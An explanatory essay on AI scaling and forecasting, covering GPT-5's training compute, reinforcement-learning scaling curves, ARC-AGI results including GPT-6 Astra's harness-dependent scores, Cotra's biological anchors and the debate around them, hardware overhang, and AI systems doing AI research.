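GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, broke the GPT series' pattern of roughly hundredfold increases in training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to stay on trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it probably did, although OpenAI has not published either model's training compute.

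Epoch AI's explanation is that the new kind of post-training was a much cheaper way to improve a model. Developers had been spending about a hundred times as much computing power on pre-training as on post-training. In a rough example, GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pre-training, and in this example it would cost another $4 million instead of another $400 million. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, or $20 million instead of $200 million. It warns that the factor of ten comes from limited data and varies between tests.

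OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI lacked the time, computing power and problems to train on for the necessary experiments, and that competitors were pressuring it. Anthropic's models, for example, had been better at coding.

The finding is good evidence against forecasting AI's abilities from training compute alone. The strongest models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 mostly used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year. But the estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Researchers needed many experiments to find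 out how to use less compute in the final run, which fits the middle claim.

It also shows how a new method can speed up progress for a while without new hardware. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training after eight months. Further growth would then require a larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore expected the fast phase to last not much more than a year, and GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

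### The new method's own curve

Reasoning models also improve with computing power. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs, one for the computing power used in reinforcement learning and one for that used in answering. In both, accuracy on AIME rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power. OpenAI did not label the amounts of computing power, so outsiders could not use the graphs to make forecasts.

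Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta or American universities, published a curve with numbers. If R is the share of new problems that a model solves after C units of reinforcement learning, their formula is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting share and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a model has made 91% of its gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times.

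The researchers tested the formula on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to results from the first 50,000 hours of graphics-chip time and used it to predict results up to 100,000 hours. The actual results followed the prediction closely. In that range, developers can forecast how much a model will improve with more computing power, much as they can for pre-training.

However, the ceiling depends on the method. The software that wrote the attempts and the software that trained the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. To reduce this mismatch, Khatri and colleagues used more precise numbers in the network's last layer, and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. If those figures are right, no amount of reinforcement learning with the less precise numbers would have enabled the model to solve 61% of the problems. A larger model also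 had a higher ceiling, so developers can also raise the ceiling by using more computing power for pre-training.

The ceilings are less certain than the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the range of most experiments. It compares the formula with a simpler one that adds the same number of percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Both fitted the measured results almost perfectly. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the computing power in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. The simpler formula must fail eventually, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems, but the data don't show where.

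### Puzzles that are hard to memorise

A model can do well on an exam because its training text contained similar questions. In 2019 the researcher François Chollet introduced a test designed to prevent this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence (ARC-AGI). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common name for human-level AI, though definitions vary. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

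*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the grid contains a row of coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes, and other shapes that also have holes. The rule is to give each shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. A person gets no explanation of the rule, and has to notice that the number of holes matters and that the rectangles are a colour key. Most people can solve such puzzles without training, because the puzzles use only simple ideas like counting and shape.

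On the original set, ARC-AGI-1, the best entry of 2020 scored 20%. By early 2024, developers had increased the computing power used for language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score by any method was still about 34%. Later that year, contest entries that adapted to each puzzle while working on it reached 55.5%. A preview of OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, then scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at $20,000 per task. The long plateau is strong evidence that larger pre-trained models were not enough for these puzzles, but o3's scores also show how much the new method gained from more computation. ARC-AGI-1 also had a weakness that favoured brute force. The 2020 entries, which mostly searched through huge numbers of possible programs, had together solved 49% of the hidden tasks.

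The designers made ARC-AGI-2 harder to solve that way by putting several interacting rules in each task. Each task was solved by at least two members of the public, and human testers succeeded in about 75% of their attempts.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium effort) | 3.0% | not given |
| November 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
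| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% | $31 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | not given |

OpenAI reported the last score itself, in *GPT-6 Astra*, and the contest used a different hidden set of tasks. The added software, from the company Poetiq, repeatedly refined the model's answers. It raised the score by 23 percentage points but cost 38 times as much, so method and computing power both contributed.

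Very small networks also did surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its own answer, has 7 million parameters, one 25,000th as many as GPT-3. It scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than the 3% that o3 had scored in May 2025 but far less than Gemini 3 Pro. This shows that a suitable method can make up for a great deal of size on this test, but not that a general system could be so small, because the model is useful only for puzzles.

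In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that high scores on ARC-AGI-2 required only engineering, but that solving it as efficiently as people do still required new science. Astra's score of 95% is consistent with the first claim. Chollet and colleagues also suspected that models had learned too much about this kind of puzzle from their training data, which would make some of the progress less general than it looks.

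### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions. A player must work out what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on whether the player finishes and on how many moves it needs compared with human players. People can solve all the games, while the best AI models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

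On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden set with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, a harness being the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises long sessions when they no longer fit in its context window.

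| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The better score also cost 28% less to achieve. Without its earlier reasoning, a model has to reinterpret the game at every move, which wastes computation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, so a modest change in ordinary software raised the score more than any available increase in reasoning effort.

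But this software needs a capable model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tested the same two settings on the public games with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for an average human tester. The largest gain came from improving the model and the software together, as with the logic solvers and computers of 1999 and 2019.

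News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had the adapter. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Comparing Astra's two scores separates the effect of the harness from that of the model, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the gap between Astra and Sol on the Standard harness came from more training compute and how much from better methods. OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which covers both.

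The rise from below 1% to 62.7% in six months somewhat exaggerates how much the models improved. ARC Prize chooses tasks that current models fail, so every new version of the test starts with scores near zero. It also found that once a model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so a moderate improvement in understanding can turn a very low score into a high one. Still, ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change", and had expected efficiency to separate people from machines for longer. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

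### A return to research, or more scaling

Ilya Sutskever, who helped to design AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was returning to an "age of research". He described 2012 to 2020 as a time of research and 2020 to 2025 as a time of scaling, when companies liked pre-training because it turned money into better models with little risk. But the supply of text is limited, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. His main reason was that models learn much less from each example than people do, so they score well on tests and then make elementary mistakes in real work. He thought computing power still mattered and expected the new research to use very large computers, though he noted that the inventors of AlexNet and the transformer had needed only a few chips.

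Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* many people cite in favour of scaling, had told Patel in September 2025 that he doubted language models would lead to human-level AI. He argued that they learn to imitate what people write, not to predict what will happen when they act, and that they stop learning when training ends. He expected systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another case of a general method beating one that relies on human knowledge. Reinforcement learning partly answers this objection, because reasoning models learn from the results of their own attempts. But people still choose the problems and decide how the answers are checked, and the models don't keep learning this way while people use them.

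Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta until 2025, still said in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text carries too little information about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and taken in some 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much as all the text in a large model's training data. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 don't refute his argument, since the games are small grids that are given to the model as text.

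On the other side, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that GPT-4.5 had improved as much as the earlier trend predicted. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm* reports his view that developers can now scale both pre-training and reasoning. tmychow checked the claim about GPT-4.5 using Meta's eight Llama 3 models of 2024, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and differ little in method. Extending their trend to GPT-4.5 gave scores about equal to, or slightly below, those OpenAI reported. On this account, developers had turned away from larger models because other improvements were cheaper, not because size had stopped helping.

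Chen offers evidence that more computing power still brings improvement, and Sutskever accepts this. But he doubts that such improvement will lead to human-level AI, and a trend in test scores can't settle that question. Events since his interview don't settle it either, because developers changed their methods and their budgets at the same time. Astra needed few moves on ARC-AGI-3, which is some evidence against Sutskever's claim that models learn slowly from new experience. However, the number of moves doesn't reflect what the model learned beforehand, which may have included similar games.

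None of the four positions amounts to the strong claim. Chen's second direction, reasoning, was itself a product of research on algorithms.

### The dispute over AGI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of Astra that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about that time, and that "it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). This is a hedged prediction about how people will later see the model, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, presented it as a claim that Astra qualifies as AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* states that OpenAI itself never made the claim.

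Some critics quoted by Live Science and Entrepreneur think the record scores depend too much on OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI replies that the settings match ordinary use and don't specifically target the test. This seems fair, since human players also remember their earlier thoughts. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, uses the term "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others.

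Part of the dispute is about definitions. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, so learning counts for more than current knowledge. The published results don't show that Astra meets the broader standard of human-level performance across intellectual work as a whole. In OpenAI's own table, Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems that almost no one could solve. It scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. OpenAI gives no human scores for those two tests, so Astra's results can't be compared with those of an ordinary professional.

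## Estimates of how much computing power could replace research

Evolution provides the best argument for the strong claim. Animals varied at random, the more successful ones left more offspring, and after hundreds of millions of years this process produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works. The procedure is simple enough to write as a program that copies, alters, tests and selects. If a computer ran it for long enough in a rich enough simulated world, it should also produce intelligence, without any more research on algorithms.

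Exhaustive search would solve chess without further research, but it would never finish. Evolution has already produced human intelligence, so the computation it took was finite, and people can try to estimate it. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, so computing power and research are partly interchangeable, but it is hard to estimate how much computing power would replace a given amount of research.

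### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made the most detailed estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), while working at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) if researchers had only the algorithms of 2020 and a few years to apply them. Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a different standard from human-level AI, though a human-level system would probably meet it.

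The brain shows that some amount of computation is enough for human-level intelligence, but Epoch AI points out that there is no obvious way to say how much went into "training" it. The total could cover one childhood or the whole of evolution. Cotra therefore used several biological quantities, which she called anchors, as guides and gave each a probability.

| Estimate | Guide | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
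|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴, adjusted to 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | about 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Network with one parameter per byte of the genome | about 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network as above, feedback within hours or days | about 3 × 10³⁴ | 45% with the next row |
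| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, feedback after months or years | about 10³⁸ | see above |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | about 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | no estimate | 10% |

The neural-network estimates multiply three numbers:

Training compute = F × H × n

F is the computation the model does per second of experience. Cotra put it at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for the model being less well designed. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether the model did well. The number of examples, n, grows with the size of the network and is roughly 10¹³ for her network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training takes 10³¹ FLOP if each example lasts 100 seconds and 10³⁷ if each lasts three years, which is within a factor of ten of her long-horizon figure.

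Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon, which is how long a model must work before it gets feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, and she expected such models to automate jobs like customer service. But evolution may have selected some human abilities, such as learning a new skill quickly, over whole lifetimes. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because researchers could probably find shortcuts, such as breaking a long task into parts and rewarding each one.

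The genome estimate is based on the size of the genomes that evolution searched through, about 750 million bytes. Training on one example per byte, with about five years of experience in each example, would take about 10³³ FLOP. Cotra doubted that anyone could design a network that compact, because by her calculation a similar network on the scale of a mouse brain should have been able to learn new video games as well as a person with about $2 million of training, and nobody had achieved this.

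### From training compute to a date

Cotra projected when developers could afford each estimated amount of computing power, given growth in spending, falling prices and better algorithms. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander. In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate to 2040.

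Most of the error Alexander later found was in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that better methods would halve the required computing power every two to three years. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which a network from 2019 matched AlexNet with one forty-fourth of the training compute, equivalent to a halving every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on that benchmark, while nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the model.

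In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compares Cotra's assumptions with later data. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected computing power and algorithms together to improve about 3.6-fold a year. In the later data, the combined improvement was 10.7-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing threefold. An improvement of twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. AlexNet's performance was also a poor baseline because it is low by modern standards, and the chess programs and the transformer both showed that a better method can save far more computing power at a higher level of performance.

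Alexander finds that the model gives almost the same date if he keeps only the estimate for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, so the biology affected the median less than the growth rates did. With the measured rates, Davidson's version forecasts 2030. Correcting the rates doesn't test whether 10³⁴ FLOP, or any other amount, would be enough.

### One lifetime of computation

The lifetime estimate is the easiest to test. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 21 lifetimes, and GPT-4 could not do the full range of human intellectual work, so one lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods OpenAI used. Even at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of the range in the earlier comparison with graphics cards, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of what training Grok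 4 took.

Cotra expected the computation of one lifetime to fall short, so she set the median for this estimate a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. This was partly because models already learned from far more experience than any person has. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar on about 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft. Babies also start with evolved structure, such as a readiness to recognise faces and learn languages. Grok 4's training used about half as much computation as Cotra's adjusted figure, so developers are only now testing her estimate.

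The lifetime figure is more useful as evidence of what a better algorithm might do. At GPT-4's cost per operation, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2 million. If someone found a method that learned as efficiently as a child, a small company could afford to use it, and the hardware overhang would be enormous. Cotra counted this low price against the estimate, arguing that rich companies would already have built such a valuable system. She also thought it unlikely that AI would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to 30% without a period of intermediate growth. Her argument is persuasive for methods that companies already had, but it is only weak evidence against a method that nobody has discovered.

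### Evolution's computing budget

Cotra estimated that evolution used 10⁴¹ FLOP. She multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation that all animal brains do each second at a typical moment. Tiny worms called nematodes account for much of that computation. About 10²¹ of them are alive at once, and she assumed that each nervous system does 10⁴ FLOP/s, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Today's seven or eight billion people add a similar amount, but humans didn't exist for most of evolutionary history.

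Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is the largest published figure for a training run, and 10⁴¹ FLOP is about 14 orders of magnitude more. How long it would take to close that gap depends on which trend continues.

| Growth in training compute | Years from 2025 to reach 10⁴¹ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fivefold a year, the recent rate | about 20 |
| 1.49-fold a year, the recent gain in AI chips per dollar | about 83 |
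| Doubling every two and a half years | about 119 |

Training compute can't keep growing at its recent rate for 20 years. If the cost of the largest runs keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, by about 2035 a single run would cost roughly $115 trillion, as much as the world produces in a year. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as prices fell and the economy expanded.

Energy is a harder limit. The best AI chips do about 10¹³ low-precision operations per joule, so 10⁴¹ operations would take 10²⁸ joules, or about 90 million years of the world's current electricity supply. Chips will improve, but erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a physical minimum called the Landauer limit. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, even chips that reached this limit would need more than 2,000 years of today's electricity supply. Computers that avoid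 erasing information could in principle use less, but nobody has built a practical one.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed the criticisms of Cotra's figure and used the Landauer limit to calculate an alternative of 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. The two figures differ by only about one year of growth in computing power at the recent rate.

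Cotra thought engineers could do much better than evolution. The number of animals alive depends on food and space, and is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival also depends on luck, while an engineer can test directly for the behaviour she wants. By Cotra's figures, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than animal brains perform in a second. If evolution were a good guide, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. But its efficiency came from decades of research on neural networks and reinforcement learning. Its success therefore suggests that 10⁴¹ is too high for developers who use good algorithms, but not that it is too high for a blind search.

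### The simulated world and the role of luck

The estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only the computation done by brains. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that a computer would also have to simulate the environment. Natural evolution needed no simulation of bodies, food, predators or weather because they physically existed. If simulating one worm's body and the soil around it took 10⁹ FLOP/s (an invented but modest figure), compared with 10⁴ for its nervous system, the total would rise to 10⁴⁶ FLOP. That would add about seven years at fivefold annual growth and about 40 at the slowest rate in the table.

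A simpler simulated world would take less computation, but it might not favor intelligence. Programmers would have to decide which features of the real world matter, which requires some of the understanding that the search was supposed to replace. Cotra is 90% confident that the amount of computation evolution used, or less, would be enough, but this estimate assumes that developers already have suitable data and environments.

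It is also unclear how lucky evolution was. People can exist only where evolution produced them, so its success on Earth is weak evidence of how often it succeeds. If only one in a million similar planets ever produced human-level intelligence, a computer might have to repeat the search a million times, which would take 10⁴⁷ FLOP, not counting the computation needed to simulate the environment. A programmer could reduce this by saving promising populations and restarting from them, but would have to recognise which ones were promising.

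Other species give some evidence of how likely evolution is to produce intelligence. Octopuses and crows solve problems well, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. Humans would exist whether or not those animals were clever, so their intelligence is a sign that evolution can reach that level without extraordinary luck. The evidence is weaker for human-level intelligence, because language and mathematics seem to have evolved only once.

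### Watts and operations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as a series of imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and an anonymous forecaster who reasons from evolution. He mainly argues that a brain and an AI system use computation so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He notes that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw that much power.

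He says the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. He expects the requirement to fall as knowledge grows, and suggests that anyone who insists on using biology should imagine it falling from the total computation evolution used towards the amount needed to run a single brain. By his account, gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small corrections, had already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude.

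Yudkowsky also applied Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress to the past. If better methods halve the computing power needed about every two years, a network from before the transformer should match GPT-2 with about twice GPT-2's training compute. He found that implausible. The fitted curves for LSTMs support him, since they imply that an LSTM would need several hundred times GPT-2's compute, if the curves hold that far.

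Yudkowsky was less successful in predicting what would replace the methods of 2020. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to Cotra's estimate for the brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, and he expected a new approach to make her calculation irrelevant. Alexander judges that no such approach has arrived and that reasoning models were too small a change to count. This seems to understate their importance, given their gains in mathematics. But developers still start with a large transformer trained on text, so the method Cotra assumed has lasted longer than Yudkowsky expected. Nobody has trained a model large enough to test his prediction about GPT directly.

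### Replies from Karnofsky, Shulman and Christiano

Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of the estimates. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) treats them as a soft upper bound, because by the time developers can afford one brute-force route to transformative AI, somebody will probably have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. New methods would bring the date forward without making the calculation useless. Karnofsky thought people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so the total amount evolution used was relevant even if it was a poor central estimate.

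Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and had reached insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses. He thought computation came close to meeting those conditions. This is a good reply to the analogy because the scaling laws have held so consistently, but those laws do not show how much computation human-level ability requires, which is what the anchors are meant to estimate.

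The bound is also less secure than it looks. The estimate based on evolution's total computation comes closest to needing no new ideas, but 10⁴¹ FLOP or more would cost too much for the estimate to constrain the date much. The neural-network estimates would become affordable sooner, but they assume that something like today's methods will keep working at a scale nobody has tried. Karnofsky acknowledged this assumption and called it "tentative and probably true", whereas Yudkowsky had called it tentative and probably false.

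Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, defended focusing on hardware in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few, so he expected computing power to explain more of the progress. He thought the total computation performed by evolution ruled out the most extreme estimates of what AI would require. He also expected the chance of success to be highest while spending was growing quickly, and to fall in later decades if growth in computing power slowed.

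Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, replied that a constant amount of research still produces better algorithms every year. She asked whether the search methods of old chess programs could match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with any reasonable advantage in computing power. Shulman pointed to evidence such as the chess experiments that Christiano had commissioned. In the same discussion, Christiano posted a comparison of the 1995 and 2015 standards of play, which gives some support to both Kosoy and Shulman.

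Christiano also argued that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. In the essay, the imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. Christiano traced this to the date *Mind Children* gives for a supercomputer as powerful as a brain. He read the book as placing the large effects of AI between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed to the book's later date for machines that surpass people. Shulman added that Moravec had expected AI to need far more computation than one lifetime of learning. Karnofsky used 2010 to 2020 as Moravec's date and still considered the forecast impressive for 1988.

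The correction removes one of Yudkowsky's main examples of a failed forecast, because Moravec's dates for cheap hardware and capable robots have not yet passed. It doesn't affect the objection about watts, which would apply equally to a forecast that happened to come true.

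## AI research done by AI, and whether progress would jump

A date for human-level AI does not show how quickly things would change around that date. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) argued in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* that the speed depends on whether hardware or software arrives last.

### Hardware overhang

Shulman and Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, examined an argument that they attributed to Moravec and others. According to this argument, hardware more powerful than the human brain will be cheap within several decades, the software will probably follow within another two decades, and human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

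Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, wrote that critics usually attack this step, and he had doubts about it too. Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved to match. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for a year probably couldn't achieve what 1,000 could in ten years.

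If hardware arrives last, the first human-level system will need about as much computing power as anyone can afford. Its owners won't be able to run many copies, and further progress will be only about as fast as hardware improvement. If software arrives last, hardware will already exceed what the system needs, so its owners can immediately run many copies or very fast ones.

Suppose a human-level program needs 10¹⁸ operations per second to work at a person's pace, and the computing power a large project can afford doubles every two years. If the program already exists when 10¹⁸ first becomes affordable, the project can run one copy then and 32 copies ten years later. If nobody finds the program until 20 years after that point, the project can run 1,024 copies on the first day. If the work can be divided among that many processors, it could instead run one copy about a thousand times as fast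 as a person, which would do a year's work in under nine hours.

When hardware capacity grows quickly, even a short delay matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. At that rate, a five-year delay would allow about 390 copies. Salamon (2011), who worked at the institute that later became MIRI, also expected that a software bottleneck would let the first human-level programs run far faster than human thought.

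A jump is therefore more likely if computing power was not enough by itself. But a sharp jump needs both spare hardware and one discovery that accounts for most of the missing ability. Chess programs improved smoothly despite a large amount of spare hardware, so Sandberg went too far in writing that it seemed hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival.

The argument also assumes that producing a program takes no more computing power than running it, which is not true of trained models. By the rules of thumb given earlier, the imaginary model trained on 10 trillion tokens could write 30 trillion tokens with the computing power used to train it. If training took 90 days, the same machines could run about 390,000 copies, each writing ten tokens a second. Real machines would manage fewer because they usually run less efficiently when writing than when training. A developer could therefore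 have many copies on the first day, even if hardware was the last requirement to be met. Whether those copies would speed up further progress depends on what they can do.

### The record so far

The broadest measures of AI ability show fast and fairly steady progress. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, using the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. This length is called the model's time horizon.

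| Model | Date | Capabilities Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 (full release) | December 2024 | 142.3 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. METR later lowered the recent values by up to 20%, and other readings put the doubling time at about four months.

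The best models reached Astra's score about two years sooner than they would have at the earlier rate. That lead built up gradually over more than two years of faster progress, so progress accelerated rather than jumped. Reasoning models are an obvious possible cause, although Epoch AI dates the acceleration to about five months before OpenAI released the first of them.

Scores on single tests have risen much more suddenly. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the rise is far too large for the corrections to explain. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose just as steeply.

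Steady improvement can produce a sudden rise in test scores. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical problem grow tenfold every six months. Its score would go from 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99% over two years, with most of the gain between months 6 and 18.

However, an average can hide a real jump in one ability, and the units of an index are partly set by convention. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that level by March 2026. If AI has suddenly improved at long tasks since then, METR's data might not show it.

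### AI systems as researchers

The newest form of the claim is that computing power can produce better algorithms. A developer with enough chips could run thousands of AI systems as researchers to look for better methods. This isn't quite the strong claim, because the research would still have to be done. But if computing power were enough to produce that research, a forecaster could again work from hardware alone.

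Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell the models. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Anthropic, describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code to using chatbots for short pieces, and then to using agents that write entire files. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, but lines of code are a better measure of activity than of progress.

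The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at the company, an example of Amdahl's law. Under this law, the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total time. If writing code takes half the time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

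In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and outsiders can't check them. It also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That is consistent with the 26% figure. If the figure is a share of working time, reducing the time for the work Claude leads to zero would make the whole only about 1.35 times as fast.

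OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to reach a much more ambitious goal, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028.

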